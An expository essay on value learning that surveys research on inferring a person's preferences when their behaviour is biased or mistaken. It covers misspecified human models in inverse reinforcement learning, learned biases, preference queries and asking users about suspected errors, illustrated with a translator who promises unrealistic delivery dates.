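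People are nonetheless quite good at working out what others want, even when those others fail. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues built a system that can do this too. It assumes that people alternate between planning and acting rather than planning everything in advance, so it can infer a goal even from a failed attempt. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues supplied the assumption about the planner themselves. It suggests that we can still infer what someone wants when we have a good idea of how people make a particular kind of mistake.

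Much of what psychologists know about biases also depends on normative assumptions. To call the planning fallacy a mistake, Buehler and colleagues had to assume that their subjects' predictions were sincere. If the subjects had wanted to sound ambitious, the same predictions would have reflected a preference.

Even knowing the exact form of a bias may not be enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines people whose impatience isn't constant over time. Under hyperbolic discounting, for example, a reward becomes much more tempting when it is close, so a translator might plan to start a job on Monday and then put it off when Monday comes. The paper shows that such people's behaviour doesn't contain enough information about their reward function to identify the best policy for them.

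One could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong hand at poker and Bob has been betting confidently. Alice matches Bob's bet instead of folding. Perhaps she wants the money and judges from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judges from his confidence that she will probably lose. Reading the steps of her reasoning could show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence, and whether she stays in when her chances are good or when they are bad. But this only works if one knows what each step refers to, and the steps in a brain aren't labelled.

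A language model can draw on a huge amount of text in which people call each other's actions mistakes, lies or matters of taste. Armstrong suggests using what people say about their values in general, not just their regrets. This still requires assuming that what people say is right, and people don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions. A model might classify the translator's replies as an honest mistake or a trick, depending on whether it was trained mostly on text about the planning fallacy or about sales tactics.

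## What happens when the assumed model of the person is wrong

An assistant has to assume something about how the translator's wants turn into emails, and this demonstrator model will be at least slightly wrong. Its mismatch with the person's real planner is called misspecification. Researchers have proved that under some assumptions a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong reward function, in which case better psychology would steadily improve assistants, but that under others it can lead to a completely wrong one, in which case even very good psychology might not help.

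### When a small error matters

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the error in a demonstrator model by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

*D* = E[log(π\*(*a*) / π̃(*a*))].

π\* is the person's real policy, and π̃ is the policy the model predicts for someone with the same reward function. The average is over the actions the person really takes. If the translator promises two days 80% of the time and the model predicts 70%, *D* is 0.8 log(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.3), or about 0.026. A list of numbers θ describes the reward function, and the error in the reward is the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one.

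Their first theorem shows that even a very small error in the model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. It holds for any demonstrator model and any set of demonstrations, as long as the possible actions form a continuous range. However small a limit one sets on the model's error, there is a possible person for whom the model stays within that limit in every situation, but the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

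In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Someone with θ near 0 likes small numbers, and someone with θ near 1 likes large ones. An observer sees the person pick 1, assumes the choice was noisily rational, and infers that θ is near 1. But suppose people with θ near 0 have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1. If that interval is a trillionth wide, they still pick from it less than once in a thousand times, so the model describes almost all their choices correctly. Yet picking exactly 1 is now much better evidence of the quirk than of a taste for large numbers, so the observer should have inferred that θ is near 0.

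This is contrived, because the proof takes the observed choice as given and then constructs a person whose quirk falls on exactly that choice. If one instead starts with a person who has such a quirk, most samples of their behaviour won't show it. The possible emails don't form a continuous range, but they can be worded in so many ways that a person with a quirk about one exact email could come close to this case.

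The second theorem is about averages over many possible samples. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most

(2/*c*) × *D*,

where *D* is now an average over the situations the person visits. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the limit on the squared error in the reward.

The condition requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, to bend downwards everywhere by at least an amount *c*, so the curve can't have two separate peaks. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and who won't switch to vanilla if the chocolate gets even better. They also give a case that breaks the condition, a small grid where going up is the best move if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Delivery dates could break it too, because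 a short promise could fit two very different levels of interest. A translator who doesn't care about a job might write "two days" without thinking, one who cares a little might check and write "four days", and one who desperately needs the work might also write "two days".

The bound can be too loose to help, as it is for the translator with a false belief. Let θ run from −1, for someone who cares only about accurate dates, to 1, for someone who cares only about winning the job. With β = log 4, a noisy-rational model without the false belief predicts "two days" 20% of the time at θ = −1 and 80% of the time at θ = 1. A translator who cares only about accuracy (θ = −1) but believes that jobs take two days writes "two days" 80% of the time, so the assistant infers θ = 1. The squared error is 4, the largest possible. The error in the model is *D* = 0.83 and *c* is about 0.31, so the formula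 gives a limit of 5.4, which is higher than any possible squared error.

The theorem also doesn't cover this translator. Hong and colleagues assume that the correct model would identify the true θ from the available data. But with the false belief, "two days" has a probability of 80% whatever θ is, so even an assistant with the correct model couldn't find θ. The assumption sets aside this problem of identifiability, as well as the ordinary uncertainty of having only a few examples.

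They then tested how more natural biases affect the inferred reward. In three simulated grids of 8 by 4 cells, a distant goal was worth 3 points and a nearer stopping point was worth 1. Lava trapped anyone who stepped in it, and 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted. An observer who assumed neither bias had to infer which of 64 candidate values between 1 and 4 the goal had. In Lunar Lander, a simple video game, the observer had to infer the landing pad's location from 10,000 observations of players who misjudged their engines or were still learning. In all of these tests, the error in the inferred reward grew with the error in the model of the person, with no sudden jumps.

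Ten people also played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the observer models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one in different proportions. The observer inferred the location more accurately the more of the human policy its model contained.

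This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number in every experiment, and the observer had far more data than five emails. The human experiment also started from a good model of how people play, and nobody has such a model for one translator's emails.

### Writing biases into the Bellman equation

To study large and systematic errors, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, wrote several biases in a common mathematical form. They start from the Bellman equation, which defines how good it is for a perfectly rational person to be in situation *s*:

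*V*(*s*) = max_a Σ_s′ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) [*r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′)].

*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to situation *s*′, *r* is the immediate reward, and γ is the discount factor. The value of a situation is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, averaged over the possible outcomes, for the best available action. To solve the equation, one starts with a guess for *V* and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing. Each bias changes one part of the equation.

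| Part of the equation | What replaces it | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | An average that favours better actions | Random errors |
| Probabilities *P* | *P*ⁿ, rescaled to add up to one | For *n* above 1, an illusion of control, where likely outcomes seem almost certain |
| Probabilities *P* | *P* × e^(ω(*r* + γ*V*)), rescaled | Optimism if ω is positive, pessimism if it is negative |
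| Reward *r* | The logarithm of one plus its size, with extra weight on losses | Loss aversion and insensitivity to large amounts |
| Sum of present and future reward | The larger of the present reward and a mix of present and future | Judging an experience by its most intense moment |
| Discount factor γ | A smaller γ, or planning only a few steps ahead | Short-sightedness |
| Fixed discounting | (*r* + *V*)/(1 + *kV*) | Hyperbolic discounting |

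Optimism is the closest of these to the planning fallacy. Suppose a job has a 10% chance of being finished in two days, and finishing on time is worth 1 point more than finishing late. With ω = 3.16, the translator would act as if the chance were 72%. But if jobs never take less than four days, the true probability of finishing in two is zero. The formula multiplies that probability, so the result is still zero, and it can't represent a belief in something that never happens.

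Chan and colleagues generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. Every action led to one of two next situations. The reward function had three numbers, each with four possible values, which gave 64 candidates. An observer watched a simulated person for 3, 15 or 30 steps and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It was scored by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. Spreading belief evenly over the 64 candidates scores log 64, or about 4.16.

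When the person had a systematic bias but the observer assumed they were merely noisy, with β = 10, the observer's inference could be worse than keeping the prior. Chan and colleagues illustrate why with a grid that has a small reward nearby and a large one further away. A short-sighted person goes for the small reward because the large one lies beyond their planning horizon. The observer assumes the person considered both, and concludes that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much as the distant one.

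An imperfect model of the person could still help. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength gave much better results than treating the person's mistakes as random noise. Assuming some short-sightedness also helped, even when it was the wrong kind, such as a low discount factor for a person who planned only a fixed number of steps ahead.

### A bias can reveal what someone wants

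An observer with the correct model of the person could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. After 30 steps, this was true at some strength of every type of bias except the one that changes the reward. Optimism with ω = 3.16 was the most informative. This is possible because many reward functions lead to the same perfectly rational behaviour, but a biased person may act differently under each.

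Chan and colleagues also found this in a driving simulation, where a driver wanted to merge between two slower cars. The driver had one of four reward functions, which put different weights on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so an observer trying to infer the reward function had a log loss of 1.383, almost the same as the log 4 (1.386) they would get by guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. The observer's log loss was then 0.690, which is like giving the true reward function a probability of 50% instead of 25%.

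They also prove that the gap can be as large as possible. Suppose one action is worth θ, which can be any whole number from 1 up to some limit, and the other is worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first action, so their behaviour gives no information about θ. A noisy-rational person takes it with probability σ(βθ), which is different for every θ. But this result assumes that the observer knows the person's exact policy. With β = 1, the probability is 98.2% for θ = 4 and 99.3% for θ = 5, and five choices are far too few to tell these apart.

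A bias can also hide information, as the translator's false belief does by making "two days" look best whatever the translator values.

In a post in the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, Steinhardt and Evans point out that a model of a person can be wrong about more than their biases. One practical difficulty is having only short-term data on each person. Suppose five emails cover the translator's first week in business, when the translator quotes short dates to attract clients and plans to stop once there are enough. An assistant unaware of this plan could mistake a temporary tactic for a permanent preference. Rohin Shah notes in his introduction to the post that this problem would disappear if one had the person's entire policy, which would include what they do later.

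Steinhardt argued earlier that machine learning is good at predicting what we can observe but less reliable at inferring what we can't. This is another reason accurate predictions can't show that an error model is right.

### Which errors each standard model tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out exactly how a person may differ from three common demonstrator models before the inferred reward function becomes wrong. It assumes unlimited data and uses two standards for success. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one. The stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order, so it must also identify the worse of two bad replies.

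The three models are optimal behaviour, noisy rationality and maximum entropy. In the maximum-entropy model, a person maximizes reward plus α times the unpredictability of their own choices. They allow for their own future randomness, so they might take a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with connections they could miss.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
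|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Noisy-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum-entropy | Any, if the person acts like a maximum-entropy person whose reward function has the same best policies | Only a wrong α |

A single slip can mislead the optimal model because it treats every action a person takes as one of the best. By the weaker standard, the noisy-rational model tolerates much more. If a translator who wants accurate dates is choosing between "two days" and "four days", the model can handle almost any pattern of slips as long as the translator writes "four days", the correct translation, more than half the time. The translator with a false belief doesn't meet this condition, because they write "two days" most often.

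The condition also shows how little the weaker standard requires. If the person's most frequent action is always a best one, an assistant can act optimally in the same environment by copying that action, without inferring anything. An assistant that uses a reward function for something copying can't do, such as comparing two drafts the translator would never write, also needs the ranking to be right. The noisy-rational model guarantees a correct ranking only if nothing but its value of β is wrong.

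None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor or in the probabilities of what happens after each action. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how much harm a small error in either can do, using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means two reward functions rank all policies the same way, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated. A small distance between the inferred and true reward functions guarantees that the person loses little if an assistant pursues the inferred one.

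By this measure, the noisy-rational model has an error of at most ε exactly when the real person behaves like a noisy-rational person whose reward function is within ε of the real person's. According to Skalse and Abate's later, longer treatment, a tolerance of 0.1 allows the reward function to change by about 20% of its size, not counting the parts that don't affect behaviour. The condition on the person's behaviour is hard to check because that requires knowing what the person wants.

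They also prove that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can lead to a reward error of about 0.5. Suppose a translator can decline a job or accept it and deliver it one step later, and the assistant assumes a discount factor of 0.98. If a reward function fits the translator's behaviour, it will fit just as well with 980 points added for accepting and 1,000 subtracted for delivering, because 0.98 × 1,000 = 980 and the two changes cancel. But if the translator's real discount factor is 0.99, the changes add up to −10, which could easily turn a good job into a bad one. With larger numbers, a smaller error in the discount factor would have the same effect. Estimates of how people discount the future vary a lot, so some error is almost certain.

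The same thing happens when beliefs about consequences are wrong. Suppose the assistant thinks that half of the clients who get a two-day promise are pleased and half are annoyed. The promise then has an average value of 1 whether the reward is 1 for either outcome, or 4 for a pleased client and −2 for an annoyed one. If 60% of clients are really annoyed, the average is still 1 under the first reward function but falls to 0.4 under the second. Again, larger numbers could make the gap arbitrarily wide.

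A third result is that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function, a tiny change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preferences. With β = 1, someone who prefers "four days" by 0.01 points writes it 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers "two days" by the same amount writes "four days" 49.75% of the time. Confusing the two does little harm, because each would lose only 0.01 points by getting the other's preferred answer. Skalse and Abate remark that the proof establishes the problem only for reward functions close to zero, which are probably rare. Requiring the reward function to be large overall wouldn't rule out such cases, since the two answers could be worth 100 and 100.01 points. The difference between them would need a minimum size.

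### Why the results seem to disagree

Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL is highly sensitive to misspecification, while Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people reliably lead to better rewards. Both can be right, because Skalse and Abate's results are mostly about the worst case. By their definition, a model fails if it gives a badly wrong answer for even one possible person. The translator who gets 980 points for accepting a job and loses 1,000 for delivering it counts as a possible person, however unlikely. Skalse and Abate explain how to relax this definition. If the true reward function very probably belongs to some set of plausible ones, and the learner always chooses from that set when it can, then the model only needs to work within the set. A set of simple reward functions without huge amounts that cancel out might exclude most of the damaging cases, but it is hard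 to make sure that the set still includes the real translator's reward function.

Hong and colleagues' bound is an average over samples of behaviour, and they assume that the correct model would find the true reward function. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases, and that the assumption of strong log-concavity is hard to interpret and mostly unexamined. They also criticize measuring errors by the distance between parameters, because doubling every reward can move the parameters a long way without changing any preference, and two weak, opposite preferences can have nearly the same parameters. These are fair criticisms of the theorem, but Hong and colleagues' experiments are still some evidence that ordinary biases don't behave like the contrived ones, at least when the reward is a single number.

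Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model can be worse than no inference. This is compatible with the bound, because their finding concerns people whose biases could be strong. The bound on the reward error grows in proportion to the model error, so it still allows a large reward error when the model is badly wrong, as it is for the translator with the false belief.

The environment where the assistant will use the reward function also matters. A new environment can magnify any small disagreement between two reward functions, so Hong and colleagues couldn't bound the loss there and compared the functions' parameters instead. Even with a correct model of the person, an inferred reward function may fail in a new environment. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the discount factor or the consequences of actions, however small, can completely reverse the function's ranking of policies.

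### What a handful of emails could satisfy

Several of these assumptions are reasonable for a matter of style, such as whether the translator prefers "Hiya" or "Dear". The translator chooses the greeting in one step and can like or dislike it for its own sake, so the assistant's model of the translator needs no discount factor or beliefs about what happens next. One number can describe the preference, and the translator will presumably write "Hiya" more often the more they like it. The next email is also much like the last five, unless it is to a very different kind of client. The translator probably writes the preferred greeting most often, so a noisy-rational model should identify it even if the translator's slips follow a different pattern from the one the model assumes.

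But Skalse and Abate's theorems assume unlimited data, and the assistant has only five emails. If the translator uses the preferred greeting 60% of the time, the other greeting will be more common in about 32% of sets of five. At 90%, this happens in less than 1% of sets. The assistant can therefore learn a strong habit from five emails, but not a mild preference.

Delivery dates meet almost none of these conditions. Their value depends on how long the work takes, how clients react, and how much the translator cares about next week compared with today. An assistant would have to know what the translator believes about the first two and how the translator discounts the future, but five emails show little of this. The translator's most frequent choice may also not be the best one by the translator's own standards, and the emails don't show whether it is.

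The assistant could attribute the short dates to the planning fallacy, a well-documented bias. Chan and colleagues' results suggest that getting the type of bias roughly right would be much better than treating a biased translator as noisy. But if the assistant assumes that the translator believes the two-day dates, it will expect the same replies from a translator who values punctuality and one who wants to win the job. It then has to rely on its prior to distinguish them, and if the translator knew all along that the work takes four days, it is ignoring good evidence.

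## Finding out whether the person erred

Two translators who write the same emails may behave differently elsewhere. One who believes that a job takes two days will probably accept another job that starts on the third day, while one who knows it takes four will keep that day free. An assistant that can see the translator's calendar could use this difference as evidence. Suppose that 80% of translators with the false belief would make such a booking, but only 10% of those who know better. A single booking then multiplies the odds that the translator has the false belief by eight.

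Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because the 80% and the 10% are assumptions about how people plan. But those assumptions are easier to defend than a guess about whether this translator values punctuality.

### Choices that only make sense with a bias

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a system that uses this kind of clue. The system models many possible people, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs, how randomly they choose and how impatient they are, and uses Bayes' rule to infer which of them would probably have acted as the observed person did. It models impatience as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* is larger for more impatient people.

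In one of their examples, Alice is looking for lunch in a town with a vegetarian cafe and two identical donut stores. She takes the shortest route toward the cafe but stops at a donut store on the way and eats there. The other donut store was closer to where she started, so she should have gone there if she had wanted a donut all along. If she had still wanted the cafe, she shouldn't have stopped.

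A made-up example shows how a bias explains this. Suppose the nearer donut store is three steps from the start, the farther one is four steps away, and the cafe is two steps beyond that. A donut is worth 10 to Alice, the cafe is worth 21, and *k* is 1. At the start, the cafe has a discounted value of 21/7 = 3, against 10/4 = 2.5 for the nearer donut store, so she heads for the cafe. At the door of the farther donut store, the donut is worth 10 and the cafe only 21/3 = 7, so she goes in. She would take the same route for any cafe value between 17.5 and 30. Below that range she would have gone straight to the nearer donut store, and above it she would have walked on to the cafe. A system that allows for this bias can therefore conclude that Alice values the cafe more than the donut she ate. Its only other explanation is that she chooses very randomly.

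Evans and colleagues compared their system with people. They told some participants that the person knew the town well, and showed them two earlier trips that suggested the person liked the cafe. These participants rated temptation as the best explanation. Participants without this information more often suggested that the person hadn't known about the nearer store, or liked the second one better. The system ranked the same three explanations highest.

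In another test, the person ate at a donut store twice and at the cafe once, taking a long detour to the cafe that avoided passing a donut store. Evans and colleagues' system gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe, and 54% of 50 participants agreed. A system that didn't model impatience inferred the opposite, because it had to treat the detour as noise. The agreement between 59% and 54% is only weak evidence, since with 50 participants, people could be evenly split. Human judgement is also an imperfect standard, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better one as a priority. It may be a decent standard for the translator, because people tend not to underestimate how long other people's work takes.

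### Learning how someone plans

Evans and colleagues had to choose the possible biases in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. Their example is a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline, and finishes late. A noisy-rational model can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who wanted to finish late.

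Learning how a person plans still requires assumptions. The first is that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't rule out the possibility that they pursue the opposite of what they want, so the method adds one of two further assumptions, each of which leads to an algorithm.

The first algorithm assumes that the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks. It has two steps:

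1. Train a neural network on those tasks to predict the person's behaviour from the environment and the reward function. The network becomes a model of the planner, including its biases.
2. In the other tasks, keep the network fixed and adjust the reward function until the network predicts what the person did.

The second algorithm assumes that the person is close to optimal:

1. Simulate perfectly rational people and train the network to plan as they do.
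2. Use this network to make a first guess at the real person's reward functions.
3. Adjust the network and the reward functions together to fit the real person's behaviour.

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on twelve simulated people moving around grids of 14 by 14 cells. One was perfectly rational, five had biases such as overconfidence or short-sightedness, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The score was the share of the maximum reward that an assistant could obtain by planning with the inferred reward function. On average, the first algorithm scored 89.5% and the second about 86%. The same kind of network scored 79.7% when they trained it to assume noisy rationality and 67% when they trained it to assume optimal behaviour. When they skipped the initial training on rational people, the second algorithm scored close to zero, as expected from the impossibility result.

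So learning the planner was better than assuming a wrong one, but the network could only approximate planning, even for someone without any bias. For the perfectly rational person, the two algorithms scored 86.9% and 86.2%, while an exact planner scored 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the approximation hurt performance more than learning the biases helped.

Their detailed results are more mixed. The exact planner also beat both algorithms for all five biased people who acted without noise, although it had no information about their biases. But for the person who was noisy but otherwise unbiased, it scored 8.7%, against more than 90% for the first algorithm, and its average over all twelve people was only 71.9%. An exact planner that allowed for more noise might have scored highest. Networks have also improved a lot since 2019, so the approximation would probably lower scores less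 today.

The amount of data is a bigger obstacle for a personal assistant. The first algorithm used 7,000 examples with known rewards, each showing what the person would do anywhere in a grid. But the same idea can work with few examples if there are only a few possible explanations. In the practice replies where only being on time matters, a translator who wants to win jobs and knows how long they take would write "four days", and one with the false belief would write "two days". If the chance of writing "two days" is again 10% for the first translator and 80% for the second, three replies of "two days" multiply the odds of a false belief by 8³ = 512. From the same replies, Ghosal and colleagues' method would learn only a lower β.

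This depends on the translator planning practice jobs the same way as real ones. A translator who takes more care in an exercise would look better informed than they are when answering a client in a hurry.

### Measuring beliefs

Economists who infer preferences from behaviour often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. They point out that some IRL methods make it implicitly by using records of what happened after each action in place of what the person expected to happen.

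Beliefs make up most of what an observer doesn't know. In a problem with ten situations and two actions, a policy gives the observer 10 numbers. Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns, even after fixing the reward of one action in each situation: 1 for the discount factor, 10 for the rewards and 200 for the beliefs. If the observer could measure the beliefs, only 11 unknowns would remain.

An observer can infer a person's beliefs from their behaviour when the reward is obvious. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, which assumes that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Anderson and colleagues also restricted the form the beliefs could take, which let them infer how servers think the direction of a serve affects their chances of winning. They argue that the servers' mistakes come from distorted beliefs.

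This method doesn't apply to the translator, whose reward isn't known, but the assistant can ask how long the next job will take before any client is waiting for a date. A translator who says "four days" and then promises two isn't making a planning error, while one who says "two days" probably is. Asking how likely the translator is to finish in two days would also show how large the error is. If the translator says 90% and none of the last five jobs was finished in two days, the error is clear without a refined theory of bias.

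The answer may be insincere, since a translator who misleads clients might not want to admit it to an assistant. Even a sincere answer doesn't show whether the translator would rather deliver on time or win the job.

### Asking which draft is better

The assistant can learn what the translator would pick by offering a choice. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes USERALIGN, a method that finds a good response by asking the user a few such questions. A model first writes a pool of responses, for instance 20. USERALIGN represents each response as a list of numbers and assumes that the user's reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with unknown weights.

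In each question, the user chooses between the response that is best under the current estimate of the weights and the one that could beat it by the most under any weights that are still plausible. The choice rules out all weights that would have led to the opposite choice. The questions stop when no response could beat the current best by more than a set amount.

Pădurean and colleagues tested this with 960 people. Among those who answered questions about food according to their own tastes, the chosen response beat the model's default answer 79.2% of the time after five questions and 85.8% after ten, compared with 43.8% for a response picked at random from the pool. Asking about random pairs did nearly as well, at 73.3% and 76.7%, and some of the difference could be chance because each figure comes from only 120 sessions. Having a few answers seems to matter more than choosing the questions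 carefully.

USERALIGN is fast because it treats every answer as consistent and free of noise. If 5% of answers are slips, ten answers will include at least one slip 40% of the time, and a slip can rule out the user's true weights. Pădurean and colleagues defend the assumption for short sessions on one task, where people usually know what they want. The assumption is less safe over longer periods. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in two datasets, the same people often gave quite different scores to similar questions. *Vision* (2026), a paper about future assistants, adds that inconsistent choices can mean someone has no fixed preference, in which case the assistant should stop asking.

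A more basic problem is that the translator with the false belief would consistently choose drafts that promise two days, so USERALIGN would find such a draft quickly and with confidence.

### Learning from reactions and wording

An assistant can also learn from what users say without being asked. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model on the user's next message, using a method called SDPO. Let *x* be the conversation so far, *y* the model's response and *o* the user's reply to it. For each token of the response, SDPO computes

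log [π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *o*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁) / π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)].

The method compares a token's probability before and after the model sees the user's reply. Training makes the token more likely if the reply raised its probability and less likely if the reply lowered it. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer and complains when the model writes a full sentence. The complaint makes the extra words less probable, so training discourages them.

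With a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, the trained model beat the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. When the user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. Unrelated replies had almost no effect. Fifty interactions are more than a handful of examples, but they come from ordinary use, so the user does no extra work.

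Suppose the assistant drafts "four days" and the translator replies "Two days, please." If this lowers the probability of "four" from 0.5 to 0.05, the formula gives log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training discourages the accurate date. The translator could send that reply because of the false belief, to win the job, or to mislead the client. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish benign from adversarial feedback. A message such as "The client is furious that I was late again" would be much more useful, but it would come days later, and SDPO learns only from the next message.

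The wording of a reaction can reveal a reason that the choice alone doesn't. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, give the example of someone who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also the expensive one. The choice fits a taste for JetBlue or a taste for expensive flights, but the wording suggests that the airline is what matters. Their model assumes that people choose words partly to get the right action now and partly to describe what they want in general:

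P(words) = α P(words to get this action) + (1 − α) P(words to describe the reward).

In a game where one player had to help another book flights, players made 2,568 requests. Using their words to infer preferences as well as to pick a flight improved accuracy by 12% in relative terms over using them only to pick a flight. Similarly, a translator's requests "Say two days, I'll be done by then" and "Say two days or they'll go elsewhere" ask for the same date but give different reasons. But the players earned points for making their preferences clear. A translator who wants to mislead clients has no such incentive, and many users will just write "two days".

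### When the answers share the bias

Asking the person helps only if the bias doesn't affect the answer in the same way as it affected the examples. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give an example of a false belief affecting an answer. A person compares two short paths taken by a robot looking for treasure. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers the path that goes left. A system that assumes the person's beliefs are correct will conclude that something valuable is on the left.

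Their solution is to score each path by

*r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + … + *r*(*s*_T−1, *a*_T−1) + *V*(*s*_T),

where *r* is the reward at each step and *V* is the person's own estimate of what will follow, whether or not it is accurate. The system learns *r* and *V* separately from the person's choices. The false belief about the left edge then ends up in *V*, while *r* still describes what the person wants. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this recovers a correct reward function if the person compares paths by imagining a consistent future after each one, and if some reward function describes their preferences about whole futures. The proof concerns preferences over all possible paths, which is far more than five emails could show.

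The formula also suggests how to ask better questions. If the translator chooses between two drafts, the story stops when the client reads the email, and everything after that depends on *V*, which includes the false belief. The assistant can instead tell both stories to the end: in the first, the translator promises two days, wins the job and delivers two days late, and in the second, the translator promises four days and the client goes elsewhere. This leaves little for *V* to cover. A translator who values punctuality should choose the second story, even while believing that real jobs take two days, and one who mainly wants work should choose the first.

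Some translators will object that they wouldn't be late. That is informative too, because someone with the false belief would say the same. But people don't always do what they say they would, and choosing the first story doesn't show whether the translator would be happy to warn the client about the delay.

### Asking about a suspected mistake

Asking such questions about every detail of every email would take too long, so an assistant needs a way to notice where a mistake is likely. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a system for robots that comes close to this. In its hypothetical example, someone teaches a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to think about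 it.

Their system, ASQ, gives each feature of the task its own β, which is close to zero for a feature the person paid no attention to. ASQ measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations, then compares this with how much it varies for simulated demonstrators who do or don't pay attention to it. A language model helps exclude features that probably don't matter to anyone. The robot then says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. Finally, it weights the old and new demonstrations differently for each feature, depending on whether the person was paying attention to that feature. In a simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, these questions helped the robot recover the person's reward function better than random questions did.

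ASQ relies on inconsistency, so it is good at finding neglect and bad at finding bias. If all five of the translator's replies had promised two days, ASQ would treat that promise as a careful choice because it never varied. The greeting would look more suspicious, even though it might vary only because the translator doesn't mind which one is used.

To suspect a consistent mistake, the assistant needs something to compare the examples with, such as records of past jobs. It could then cite those records when it asks the person, "Your last five jobs like this took four days. Do you still want to promise two?"

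The assistant also has to keep track of what the user has confirmed. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes an assistant that suggested buying audiobooks read by their authors. The user asked about a passport instead of responding, but the memory software stored the suggestion as the user's preference. When the user later wanted another audiobook, all four models tested followed this supposed preference without checking. If the translator's assistant had proposed "two days" in an earlier draft and the translator had sent the email without comment, it would be weak evidence of what the translator wants, and the assistant shouldn't store "two days" as a confirmed choice.

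### When a question is worth its cost

Even a good question interrupts the user, so whether it is worth asking depends on how likely a mistake is and on what the assistant would otherwise do. Suppose a pattern in the examples has a 0.5 probability of being a mistake. Copying a mistake causes the user a loss of 10, and correcting a real preference causes a loss of 4. The expected loss is 0.5 × 10 = 5 from copying the pattern and 0.5 × 4 = 2 from correcting it, so without asking, the assistant should correct it. A question that always gets the right answer removes the remaining expected loss of 2, so it is worth asking if the interruption causes a loss of less than 2.

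For a probability *p*, the most that a question can be worth is the smaller of 10*p* and 4(1 − *p*).

| Probability of a mistake | Expected cost of copying | Expected cost of correcting | Most that a question is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 29% | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

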